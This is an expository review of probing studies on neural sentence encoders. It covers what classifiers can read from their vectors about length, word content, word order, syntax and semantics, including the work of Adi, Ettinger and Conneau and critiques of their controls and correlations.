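The translation encoders scored slightly below the lookup on part of speech, much as in the semantic tagging study. They beat it at all three phrase levels, whatever the target language, while the autoencoder did not do so consistently. Beating the lookup is better evidence for syntax than the earlier tagging scores, because no fixed rule that uses only the current word can do better than the lookup. The hidden states must therefore make some information about the preceding words available. Scores for the five foreign target languages differed by less than two points at each level, even though BLEU scores ranged from 25 for Chinese to 56 for Spanish.

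Chang and Rafferty then read the 50 sentences with the highest great-grandparent accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. Sixteen of the worst left out a form of "to be", as in "pronounced the homework finished", or placed two noun phrases side by side, as in "Grant, the star baker". None of the best did either. Infinitives, which are marked by "to", occurred in 26 of the best and 5 of the worst. Chang and Rafferty concluded that the encoders rely on explicit cues. This is plausible, but the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best 9.3, so length may account for some of the contrast. Longer sentences have more room for an omission and tend to have more complicated trees.

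They also compared the encoders with a conventional parser built around explicit grammar rules. The parser was 7% to 9% less accurate overall, but did 9% better on the 50 sentences that were worst for the translation encoders. Almost any other system would benefit from a comparison on sentences where the encoders happened to fail. It is more telling that the parser also did 6% better on those sentences than an LSTM trained directly on the phrase labels. The two kinds of LSTM tended to fail on the same sentences, which suggests that the architecture limits what syntax they can pick up.

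Most translation systems had by then moved to the Transformer, which drops recurrence and uses attention inside the encoder, so that each word's vector draws on those of all the other words. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained classifiers on its layers and found a good deal of syntactic information at every layer, with semantic information easier to extract from the higher ones. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop where they presented this, also describes an approach that needed no trained classifier, which Mareček and Rosa developed further in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019). They built phrase trees directly from the attention weights, using a procedure with no knowledge of grammar, and compared them with standard parse trees. Any match therefore can't come from a classifier that learned grammar from labelled examples. The 2018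 version of the method often found noun phrases and short verb phrases but not larger units.

If encoders pick up much of the grammar they need, teaching them more should bring little benefit. *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed* (2019) tests this on German-to-Czech and Czech-to-English translation. One method mixed parsing examples into the training data, which didn't help when there was plenty of data. The other trained part of the encoder's attention to reproduce the grammatical links between words, which improved the translations. But replacing those links with a simple chain from each word to its neighbor improved them just as much, so the gain probably didn't come from the grammar.

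## Does a sentence vector record length, words and word order?

A classifier that predicts voice or phrase structure may only be detecting a telltale word or the sentence's length, so it helps to know how well a sentence vector records such simple properties. Adi and colleagues tested the three they considered most basic: a sequence's length, its items and their order. These tests need no parser or grammatical labels, because a short program can compute the correct answers from the sentences.

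### The three tasks

The team took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They used 150,000 to train classifiers and split the rest evenly between tuning and testing.

In the length task, the classifier receives a sentence vector and chooses one of eight length ranges, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. A classifier that always chose the most common range, 5–8, would be right 20.1% of the time.

For the word-content task, the classifier receives a sentence's vector joined end to end with a word's vector, and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. The team made two examples from each sentence, one with a word that occurs in it and one with a word that doesn't, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. When they drew the absent words at random from the whole corpus, classifiers tended to memorize which words were usually present and which were usually absent, and made little use of the sentence. The team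 therefore chose each absent word from those that served as a present word for some other sentence. If "shopkeeper" appears in both roles, the classifier can't determine the answer from the word alone.

In the word-order task, the classifier receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which word comes first. The team used every pair twice, once in each order, so guessing again gives 50% accuracy.

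### The encoders and the classifier

The main comparison was between two encoders trained on the same million Wikipedia sentences. One averaged word2vec vectors, and the other was an LSTM autoencoder whose last output served as the sentence vector. The team built each encoder with 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 dimensions.

They also tested skip-thought, a published encoder that resembles an autoencoder but learns to predict the sentences before and after the current one. Because its vectors have 4,800 numbers and its training text was different, they called a direct comparison "unfair" and used skip-thought mainly to show what the method could reveal.

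The classifier was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, which the team tuned carefully for each task. A linear classifier would not have worked for word content, because it would only add a score computed from the sentence vector to a score computed from the word vector. The word's score would be the same for every sentence, so the classifier could not detect whether a particular sentence contained the word. In the word-order task, the sentence vector would not help a linear classifier, since every sentence appears once with each answer.

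### What the classifiers could predict

With enough dimensions, the LSTM's vectors gave a length accuracy of 82% to 87%. The averages reached 45% to 65%, far above the baseline. The team had not expected an average to reveal length at all. On word order, the LSTM's 1,000-dimensional vectors reached 91% and the averages reached 70%.

Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin on word content, and the team recommended them for tasks that depend on which words occur. Every encoder's accuracy fell roughly linearly as sentences got longer.

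The LSTM's word-content accuracy peaked with vectors of 750 numbers and dropped at 1,000, although its BLEU score, which here measures how closely the decoder reproduces the original sentence, kept rising. Length accuracy stayed about level from 300 numbers upward while BLEU improved. The team suggested that a larger decoder is so good at producing plausible sentences that the encoder can pass on less information about the words. They concluded that BLEU is a poor way to choose an encoder if the decoder will be discarded.

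Part of the word-content scores probably comes from the word alone. "The" occurs in so many sentences that it can seldom serve as an absent word, so a classifier can improve its score by predicting that very common words are present, whatever the sentence vector contains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction*, ran a similar test on summed word vectors and got 97% accuracy for the 100 most frequent words, but only 60% for words ranked between 500 and 1,000. In a follow-up study, *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) also reported that a word's frequency affects how well the encoders record it. Some of this effect could come from real differences in how well the vectors record common and rare words, but a bias toward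 predicting that common words are present would produce the same pattern. Training a classifier without the sentence vector would show how much of the accuracy comes from that bias.

### Why an average reveals length

An average of word vectors carries information about sentence length, even though averaging divides by the number of words. Adi and colleagues attributed this to the vector's norm, which is its distance from zero (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Averages over more words tend to have smaller norms.

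If a sentence has n words with vectors w₁ to wₙ, and s is their average, then

‖s‖² = (1/n²) · (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ)

The first sum contains one term per word. The second contains the dot products of different words' vectors, which are positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. If word vectors are spread evenly around zero and the words are unrelated, these products roughly cancel. If every word vector also has a norm of 1, the first sum is n, so ‖s‖² is about n/n² = 1/n, and the norm is about 1/√n.

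For a sentence of 5 words, this gives a norm of 1/√5, or about 0.45. For 20 words it gives 1/√20, or about 0.22, so four times as many words halve the norm. The differences get smaller as sentences get longer. Between 5 and 8 words the norm falls from 0.45 to 0.35, but between 30 and 33 words it falls only from 0.183 to 0.174, a difference that chance variation between sentences can easily hide. An average should therefore distinguish the lengths of short sentences well but those of long sentences badly.

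Under these assumptions, a multilayer perceptron can use the norm to tell long sentences from short ones, but a linear classifier cannot. The vectors of short sentences form a shell around zero, those of long sentences form a smaller shell inside it, and no flat boundary can separate the two.

When Huang and colleagues summed word vectors instead of averaging them, the norm grew with sentence length. The same calculation predicts this: the sum is n times the average, so its norm is about √n.

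Real word vectors often aren't spread evenly around zero, and they may share a component that averaging preserves. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes the average of n vectors inside a modern language model as their shared mean plus noise that shrinks as 1/√n. As n grows, the norm of the average levels off at the norm of the shared mean instead of falling toward zero, and the average points more and more in the shared direction.

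The table shows this calculation for word vectors with a typical norm of 1 and a shared part with a norm of 0.3. The last column gives the cosine between the average and the shared part. A cosine is 0 when two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Words in sentence | Norm without a shared part | Norm with a shared part | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
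| 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

When word vectors have a shared part, sentence length affects both the norm and the direction of their average. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested which of the two a classifier relies on. They averaged GloVe word vectors and trained a multilayer perceptron to predict which of six length ranges a sentence fell in. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.948 with intact vectors and 0.938 when they randomized each vector's norm but kept its direction. It fell to 0.548 when they randomized the direction but kept the norm, and to 0.500 when they randomized both.

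Klubička and Kelleher found the predicted relation, with longer sentences having vectors with smaller norms, and concluded that GloVe averages store some length information in the norm. But their figures also imply that the classifier could get nearly all the information it needed from the vectors' direction alone. A shared component would explain this, and so would any token that occurs about once per sentence, such as the final period, because it makes up a fifth of an average over 5 tokens but only a twentieth of an average over 20.

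The score of 0.548 may understate how much information about length the norm contains, because the classifier had to learn to add up 300 squares from otherwise random numbers, which is hard for a small network. This doesn't affect the 0.938, which the classifier reached without a useful norm. The 2016 study averaged word2vec vectors, for which the balance between norm and direction may be different. Still, the norm is probably only part of the reason length can be predicted from averages.

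### Word order without a sentence

The 70% accuracy for averages on word order looks impossible at first, since averaging discards the order.

But the classifier also receives the vectors of the two words, and some words tend to come before others. An article usually precedes a noun, and "however" often opens a sentence. To measure how much of the accuracy this explains, Adi and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the word pair alone, without the sentence vector. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points for averages, but by much more for the LSTM.

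So about 17 of the 20 points by which the averages beat guessing come from the word pair. The team attributed the other 3 to the way word order depends on which other words are present. For example, "locked" probably comes before "door" in a sentence about a shopkeeper locking a door. If the sentence also contains "was" and "by", it is more likely to be passive, with "door" first. An average can supply such hints because it records which words occur.

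The LSTM's 91% should therefore be compared with the accuracy a classifier can reach from the word pair alone, which is in the high sixties for the averages' word vectors, and not with 50%. The control also shows that the team's description of averages as encoding "a non-trivial amount of information regarding word order" is misleading. Their later wording, that averages can help to reconstruct the order, is more accurate. When Conneau and colleagues redesigned the tasks, they gave the classifier only the sentence vector, because they thought the extra word vectors were "polluting sentence-level evaluation".

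The summed vectors that Huang and colleagues tested can't record order either, because the sum is the same whatever order the words are in. Yet accuracy was 73% for neighboring words, 83% for words with three others between them, and 70% for words with four or more between them. These differences must come from the words themselves and typical English word order. Comparing word-order scores at different distances therefore requires the score obtained from the word pair alone at each distance.

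### Shuffled sentences

An encoder trained on ordinary text might also depend on ordinary word order. For instance, it could record the order of "the" and "door" well because that order is common, but do badly on an unusual sequence. To test this, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and repeated all three tasks without retraining the encoders.

Averaging ignores word order, so the averaged vectors stayed the same. Length and word-content scores therefore did not change, and word-order accuracy fell to chance.

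On shuffled sentences, the autoencoder's scores on all three tasks were close to those on normal sentences, with a small drop in word order. This is stronger evidence that the sentence vector records word order than the original 91%. In a randomly shuffled sentence, the two words give no clue to which comes first, so nearly all of the classifier's accuracy above 50% has to come from the vector. The drop may not mean that the encoder did worse, since shuffling also removed the clues that the classifier used to get from the word pair.

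Skip-thought was more sensitive to shuffling, which lowered its length accuracy from 82.1% to 68.2%, its word-content accuracy from 79.7% to 76.4% and its word-order accuracy from 81.1% to 76.5%. The team concluded that this encoder is specialized for natural text. The loss of almost 14 points on length is the best support for that conclusion, because the length task doesn't include a word pair from which a classifier could guess the answer. It is less clear why the two encoders differ. The training task is a likely reason, because an autoencoder has to reproduce every word it reads, while skip-thought only needs whatever helps to predict the neighboring sentences. But the encoders also differed in vector size, type of recurrent network and training text.

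Shuffling the input words hurt the autoencoder's decoder much more than it hurt the classifiers. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the decoder's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Because the encoder's vectors still did well on the three tasks, Adi and colleagues suggested that most of the language-specific knowledge is in the decoder, which researchers discard. This is plausible because a decoder builds a sentence word by word, and its predictions of the next word are useless if the words are in random order.

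However, the three tasks are much easier than reproducing a sentence. A sentence of 20 words contains 190 pairs of words, so a classifier that orders 91% of pairs correctly would still get about 17 wrong. When sentences are shuffled, the encoder might also lose many details that these tasks don't test, which could explain some of the fall in BLEU.

The shuffling test also helps with a weakness in the study's design. All 200,000 sentences, including the test sentences, came from the million used to train the averages and the autoencoder. The team chose them deliberately, to examine each encoder on what were presumably its best vectors, but the scores might be higher than they would be on new sentences. (Skip-thought was trained on other text, although Conneau and colleagues later described all three encoders as trained on the probing data.) The autoencoder's scores barely changed on shuffled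 sentences, which are almost always sequences it has never encountered, so memorizing particular sentences can't explain much of its performance. The shuffled sentences still contained words that had appeared together in training, so the test doesn't show how the encoder would handle text on other subjects or in another style.

### When a classifier fails

Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector doesn't encode that property, or at least not in a useful form. The qualification matters because the failure of one type of classifier doesn't show that the information is absent. It does suggest that the information is hard to use in practice, since most users feed the vector to another small classifier. If a carefully tuned multilayer perceptron can't find the words after training on 150,000 sentences, a similar network that sorts film reviews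 probably won't find them either.

The team's own results show why the unqualified claim is risky. The LSTM's fall in word-content accuracy at 1,000 numbers could mean that the vector holds less about the words, as they suggested, or that it holds as much as before in a form that is harder for the classifier to use. The decoder's rising BLEU score fits both explanations. Conneau and colleagues favored an explanation like the second for their own autoencoder, which scored nearly perfectly on length but poorly on word content. They thought it might store the words in a complex way that their classifier could not easily read.

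The averages also got much worse at word content above 300 dimensions. Lost information is an unlikely cause here, because averaging works the same way at every size and larger vectors have more room to keep different words apart. But at 1,000 dimensions the sentence vector and word vector together give the classifier 2,000 numbers to relate, compared with 600 at 300 dimensions, and it has no more sentences to learn from. A million sentences may also be too few to train good word vectors of that size. Either problem would lower the score even if averaging lost no information.

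A result from Huang and colleagues raises the same difficulty. They added a separate vector for every pair of neighboring words to their sums, so that "dog chased" and "chased dog" contributed different vectors. The sums then contained some information about local order, but the classifier's accuracy for neighboring words was 72%, compared with 73% before. The classifier may have been unable to pick out the pair's vector from the sum. The pair may also have had no vector of its own, because the team kept only the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

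### Surface properties

Adi and colleagues conceded that their tasks measure only how well a vector preserves the surface features of a sentence, not whether the encoder generalizes about syntax or meaning. A list of each word's number in a dictionary would contain the answers to all three tasks, but it would not place "locked" closer to "closed" than to "banana". A high score therefore does not show that an encoder is good in general.

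The tasks are also not tied to any practical application. The team thought encoders that preserve length and order would probably suit parsing, and those that preserve words would suit text classification, but they didn't test this. They acknowledged that their conclusions might hold only for the data they used, though they considered a large Wikipedia sample representative of English for such basic properties. They left tests of syntax and meaning to future work.

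## Which grammatical and semantic properties can be read from a sentence vector?

A vector can record all the words of a sentence and their order without making it easy to extract who did what to whom. For example, the professor does the recommending in both "the professor recommended the student" and "the student was recommended by the professor", although the nouns appear in opposite orders. To test for such properties, Ettinger and colleagues constructed artificial sentences designed to rule out shortcuts. Conneau and colleagues used natural sentences from books and tested more properties on many more encoders.

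### Artificial sentences for roles and negation

The agent of a verb is whoever performs the action. In 2016, Ettinger and colleagues proposed choosing a noun and a verb, such as "professor" and "recommend", and training a classifier to detect whether the professor is the agent. Every sentence should contain both words, so that the classifier can't use their presence to find the answer. Relative clauses also make word order misleading. In "the school that hired the professor recommended the researcher", "professor" comes right before "recommended", but the school is the agent.

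They proposed a similar test for negation. Detecting the word "not" is easy, so all the test sentences should contain it and differ in what it negates. For example, the professor recommended the researcher in "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher", but not in "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher".

Ettinger and colleagues' pilot experiment covered only the simplest case, active and passive sentences in which "school" was either the agent or the one acted upon. Logistic regression reached 91% on skip-thought vectors and about 48% on two kinds of averaged word vectors, where guessing gives 50%. This is weak evidence about meaning because, as they pointed out, a rule about word order is enough to classify sentences this simple.

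In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018), Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues carried out the plan with a program that generates sentences. The researcher specifies part of an event, such as a professor helping a student, and the program fills in the other nouns and verbs, the tense, the voice, any negation and at most one relative clause. The correct labels come from the description of the event, so they don't depend on a parser's accuracy. All the nouns denote people, and any of them can plausibly be the subject or object of any verb, so plausibility can't be used to identify the agent.

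In the role task, the classifier receives the sentence vector and codes for one noun and one verb, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent. In the negation task, it receives the vector of a sentence with two verbs and one "not", along with a code for one of the verbs, and predicts whether that verb is negated. The program inserts adverbs, as in "not really helping", so that "not" isn't always next to the verb it negates. The team also repeated Adi and colleagues' word-content and word-order tasks on the generated sentences.

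To keep the classifier from memorizing phrases, the team excluded from training the noun–verb pairs used in the role test and some of the adverbs used in the negation test. They also tested averaged word vectors, which can't record order, so a score above 50% on a task that requires order would reveal a shortcut in the data. When the team replaced either the sentence vectors or the word codes with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance on every task.

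| Accuracy in % (guessing gives 50) | Both words present | Word order | Agent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-thought, forward only | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

Averaged word vectors scored 55% on word order, much closer to chance than the 70% that Adi and colleagues had found on Wikipedia sentences. The sequence encoders' scores of around 90% therefore reflect the order of words in the sentence.

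The high negation scores probably come from a simple rule. Ettinger and colleagues suggested that the encoders link "not" to the next verb, which gives the right answer in sentences like these however many adverbs come between. This would also explain why the skip-thought version that processes sentences in both directions did worse, since its backward half reaches the verb before "not". The smaller size of each half, 1,200 numbers instead of 2,400, may also contribute.

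No encoder scored above 64% on identifying the agent. InferSent, a published encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did no better than chance, even though that judgment seems to require knowing who did what. The team concluded that these encoders fall well short on semantic roles, but the classifier may be partly responsible for the low scores. Its hidden layer was as wide as its input, so it had almost six million weights to train on only 4,000 examples. That was enough to learn word order, but identifying the agent requires combining word order with voice and clause structure. A larger training set would be an easy way to check, since the program can generate as many sentences as needed.

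### Ten tasks on natural sentences

Conneau and colleagues followed four rules in designing their tasks:

1. The classifier receives a single sentence vector and nothing else.
2. Large training sets must be possible, in case a property is encoded in a way that only a multilayer classifier can detect.
3. The data must control for telltale words, sentence length and similar shortcuts.
4. The tasks should cover an interesting range of linguistic properties. They considered this the most important rule, and called their selection reasonably representative but not exhaustive.

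Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, with the same number from each class. The sentences are from the Toronto Book Corpus and are 5 to 28 words long. The grammatical labels were produced with the Stanford Parser. Most of the examples in the table come from the tasks.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges | "I can't wait to show you and Mr. Taylor." (9–12 words) |
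| Word content | Which one of 1,000 words occurs | "She eyed him skeptically." ("eyed") |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighboring words have swapped places | "This new was information." (swapped) |
| Tree depth | Number of levels in the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | "The shopkeeper locked the door." (5) |
| Top constituents | Sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine." (adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase) |
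| Tense | Tense of the main verb | "The shopkeeper locked the door." (past) |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | "The hobbits waited patiently." (plural) |
| Object number | Singular or plural direct object | "He received the 200 points." (plural) |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | "I didn't come here to reunite you", originally "undermine" (changed) |
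| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories." (swapped) |

Conneau and colleagues classed the first two tasks as surface information, the next three as syntax and the last five as semantics, though they admitted that the line between syntax and semantics was somewhat arbitrary.

The controls differ by task. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so the team selected sentences to remove this link. A classifier given only the length then reached 18.1% on tree depth, against 17.9% for always guessing the same class. No target noun in the two number tasks, and no target verb in the tense task, appears in both training and test sentences. In the odd-man-out task, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbors that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so a classifier can't identify it just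 by finding a rare pair.

That last task still has a different kind of bias. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word in a sentence is associated with each class, scored 38% on it, well below chance. This is probably because no word used as a replacement in the training sentences is used as one in the test sentences. If the classifier learned in training that "spoonful" was a sign of tampering, the word could appear in the test only as an original word, where it would point to the wrong answer.

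### Encoders, baselines and upper bounds

The team compared three encoder architectures. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, which run one LSTM forward through the sentence and another backward. BiLSTM-last uses the last hidden state as the sentence vector. BiLSTM-max takes the highest value across all words for each position in the vector. The third was a gated convolutional network, which slides small windows over the words, passes the results through gates like those of an LSTM, and takes the highest values in the same way as BiLSTM-max.

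They trained each architecture on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish, using about two million sentences from the European Parliament. The others were autoencoding, producing a parse tree, producing the next sentence in a book (a version of skip-thought), and natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that SICK tests and InferSent was trained on. They also tested each architecture without training. Every encoder used the same pretrained fastText word vectors, which stayed fixed during training, so better word vectors can't explain differences between encoders.

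The classifier was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, except on the word content task, where logistic regression worked better. The table shows the main baselines alongside three versions of BiLSTM-max.

| Accuracy in % | Most common class | Word counts (naive Bayes) | Average of word vectors | Untrained | English to French | Parse trees | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
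| Sentence length | 20.0 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 100 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
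| Object number | 50.0 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 85.0 |

The human bounds measure different things. For bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, online workers judged 1,000 sentences per task, and the bound is the accuracy of their majority vote. After the team removed unreliable workers, the odd-man-out sentences had only 2.5 judgments each on average, so that bound is rough. For the five tasks that depend on the parser, one of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task, and the bound is the share the parser labeled correctly, which is the score a person who made no mistakes would get against the parser's labels.

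### Redundancy in tense and number

Classifiers using averaged word vectors identify the tense of the main verb with 89.1% accuracy, although the averages contain no information about which verb is the main one. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to redundancy, since the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. Word vectors reflect tense, so their average reflects the majority tense, which a classifier can use without locating the main verb. The naive Bayes classifier relied on similar cues. The words it associated most strongly with each tense included "lied" and "announced" for the past and "chuckles" and "frowns" for the present.

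This weakens the tense task as a test of grammar. The English-to-French encoder beats the averages by only 0.4 points, so its 89.5% doesn't show that its vector identifies the main verb. A more informative test would use only the 4.8% of sentences, about 480 of the 10,000, where the main verb's tense differs from the majority.

Subject and object number are less redundant. The subject has the same number as most nouns in its sentence in 75.9% of cases, and the object does in 78.7%. The averages score slightly higher, at 82.1% and 79.8%, so the classifier must also be using other cues. Verb forms are probably one such cue for subjects, since "was" and "were" differ in number. The translation encoder beats the averages by eight to nine points on both tasks, which is better evidence that its vector contains information about what the subject and object are.

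The team was more surprised that averaged word vectors scored 68.1% on top constituents. The researchers suggested that word vectors also reflect parts of speech, which give clues to the sentence's structure. For example, questions like "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word and often contain an auxiliary verb.

### Scores above the human bound

The encoder trained to produce parse trees reaches 95.1% on subject number, above the upper bound of 88.0%. Its training trees came from the Stanford Parser, which also labeled the probing data. Conneau and colleagues therefore concluded that its high scores on five tasks, including tense and number, were probably an artifact of the encoder learning to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

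Exceeding the bound is not enough to show this. The bound rests on 200 sentences, so its margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, and the translation encoder's 90.3% could be above it through sampling error alone. Even the averages exceed the bound on tense. Any classifier trained on the parser's labels can learn some of the parser's predictable mistakes, whichever encoder supplies the vectors. But 95.1% is too far above 88.0% to be sampling error, and that encoder's training gave it far more opportunity to learn those mistakes.

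Copied parser errors don't account for all of the lead of the encoder trained to produce parse trees. That encoder also has the best BiLSTM-max score on bigram shift, 82.1% against 73.7% for the French translation encoder, and the labels for that task don't depend on the parser. Learning to produce trees seems to make the vectors more sensitive to sentence structure as well. Separating the two effects for tense and number would require hand-corrected labels.

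### The untrained encoder and the replaced word

The untrained BiLSTM-max detects a replaced word as well as the trained versions do, with 73.3% accuracy. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". They ruled out word order as the explanation because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, and they called for a more thorough investigation.

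Their comparison with human judges suggested a problem. About half of the sentences that both had judged were altered, but people labeled 38% as altered and the classifier labeled 83%. Even if the classifier caught every altered sentence, it would have mislabeled so many intact ones that its accuracy on this sample could be at most about 69%, lower than on the full test set. The team described its errors as "opaque".

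Other researchers got much lower scores on the same task. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, tested eleven published encoders, and the best scored 59.2%. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested a random bidirectional LSTM that also took the highest value at each position, and it scored 49.7%, which is chance. Their use of logistic regression doesn't explain the gap, because Conneau and colleagues used it too and got 73.0%. The two studies used different word vectors and encoder sizes.

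The original scores suggest that the cause is the step that takes the highest values. All eight BiLSTM-last encoders, which lack this step, scored between 49.6% and 55.6%. Of the sixteen encoders that use it, ten scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, regardless of how they were trained. Such different encoders would be unlikely to score within half a point of each other if each detected odd words in its own way.

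Wieting and Kiela describe a fault that could produce this pattern. Software usually processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If the encoder includes this padding when it takes the highest value at each position in the vector, any position whose real values are all negative becomes zero. Which sentences are affected depends on how the software groups them, and the grouping can be related to the labels. In one collection of film reviews, the fault changed 23% of the vectors, and 91% of those belonged to positive reviews, so the zeros partly revealed the label. Wieting and Kiela did not test whether this also happened in the odd-man-out task, so the explanation is unproven. Still, the 73.3% is poor evidence that an untrained network can detect an out-of-place word.

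### Architecture and training task

Conneau and colleagues found that encoders with similar scores on their training task can have quite different vectors. BiLSTM-last and BiLSTM-max translate into French about equally well, with BLEU scores of 27.3 and 27.0, but BiLSTM-max did better on nearly all the probing tasks. Its biggest leads were on odd man out (73.2% against 52.0%), bigram shift (73.7% against 62.3%) and tree depth (51.7% against 42.4%). Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM also scored far below the untrained BiLSTM-max on all three, so BiLSTM-max's advantage may come partly from the same padding fault. On top constituents, tense, subject number and object number, where padding seems to matter less, the two translation-trained encoders are within about 1.5 points of each other.

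The choice of target language made little difference to probing scores. The encoder trained to translate into Finnish had a BLEU score of only 14.7, but it equaled the French one on subject number and stayed within about two points of it on every other task. During training, most probing scores leveled off early while translation kept improving. The word content score continued to rise, and the sentence length score fell. The team interpreted this as a sign that an encoder loses superficial information as it captures deeper properties.

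Training on inference gave lower scores than translation on most probing tasks but the best results on downstream tasks. For example, it scored 79.2% on the sentiment of film reviews, against 76.5% for the French encoder. Word content was the only probing task on which it did much better than translation, scoring 87.3% against 58.3%, while the autoencoder scored 17.5%.

### What correlations with downstream tasks can show

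Conneau and colleagues then compared probing and downstream scores across more than 40 encoders using rank correlation, which is 1 if the encoders rank in the same order on two tasks and −1 if the order is reversed. Word content correlated positively with every downstream task, and sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. After word content, odd man out and coordination inversion correlated positively with the most downstream tasks.

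Conneau and colleagues concluded that, at least for the models of the time, the downstream tasks don't require very abstract knowledge, and that information about the words helps a lot. In their conference slides, they asked whether the field was using the right downstream tasks. They suggested that the negative correlation arises because an encoder that discards length can use the capacity for more interesting properties.

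Such a correlation helps to predict which encoder in a similar collection will do well. It can't show that the downstream classifier uses the information about words, or that an encoder would improve if its vectors recorded words better, because the training task can affect both scores. For example, the autoencoder and the parse-tree encoder score high on length but low on word content and downstream tasks, and any of their other shortcomings could have caused the poor downstream results.

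Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between word content and film-review sentiment is about 0.4 for the eight BiLSTM-max encoders. Without the autoencoder and the parse-tree encoder, it is about −0.4. Eight encoders are too few for either number to be reliable, but the change of sign shows that two unusual training tasks can create a positive correlation. The full set of 40 also contains many similar encoders, such as translation encoders that differ only in target language, so it provides less evidence than 40 independent encoders would. The padding fault could add to the correlation for odd man out, since it may have raised the same encoders' scores on both the probing task and the downstream tasks.

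In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) calculated the correlations for a different set of encoders, the eleven that Perone and colleagues had tested, and found the main result reversed. Sentence length had the highest average correlation with downstream tasks, at 0.83, and word content had the lowest, at 0.04. They concluded that it remains unclear how much downstream tasks benefit from the properties that probing tasks measure.

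Vector size may be part of the reason. Perone and colleagues' encoders produced vectors of 300 to 4,800 numbers, and Eger and colleagues showed that larger vectors tend to do better on downstream tasks, even when they are only averages of larger word vectors. If size also makes length easier to predict, it would raise both length-prediction and downstream scores. To show that a downstream classifier relies on a property, an experiment would have to change that property in the vectors and measure the effect.

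### Release and later use as a benchmark

In their conclusion, Conneau and colleagues wrote that the encoders capture a wide range of properties, "well above those captured by a set of strong baselines". This is true of subject number, object number and top constituents for the better-trained encoders, but hardly of tense. They also wrote that BiLSTM-max encoders, once trained, "detect semantic acceptability without having been exposed to anomalous sentences before". The encoders had not seen such sentences, but the classifiers had been trained on 100,000 labeled examples per task. Training the encoders added nothing on odd man out, and for the French encoder it added only three points on bigram shift and seven on coordination inversion.

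The team released the ten probing tasks as part of SentEval, a free toolkit that Conneau and Douwe Kiela had built to test sentence encoders on standard downstream tasks. Other researchers could now score an encoder on both probing and downstream tasks. The team hoped the probing tasks would become a standard benchmark, but said they were not meant to encourage models designed to score highly on them, and wrote in the slides that sentence embeddings "need not be good on probing tasks".

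Within weeks, Perone and colleagues used the tasks to compare encoders, including averaged vectors from ELMo. ELMo is a language model, a network trained to predict words from their context, so its vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. Its averaged vectors reached 85.2% on bigram shift, while the next best encoder, skip-thought, reached 70.2%. An average of such vectors can therefore reveal word order, unlike an average of fixed word vectors.

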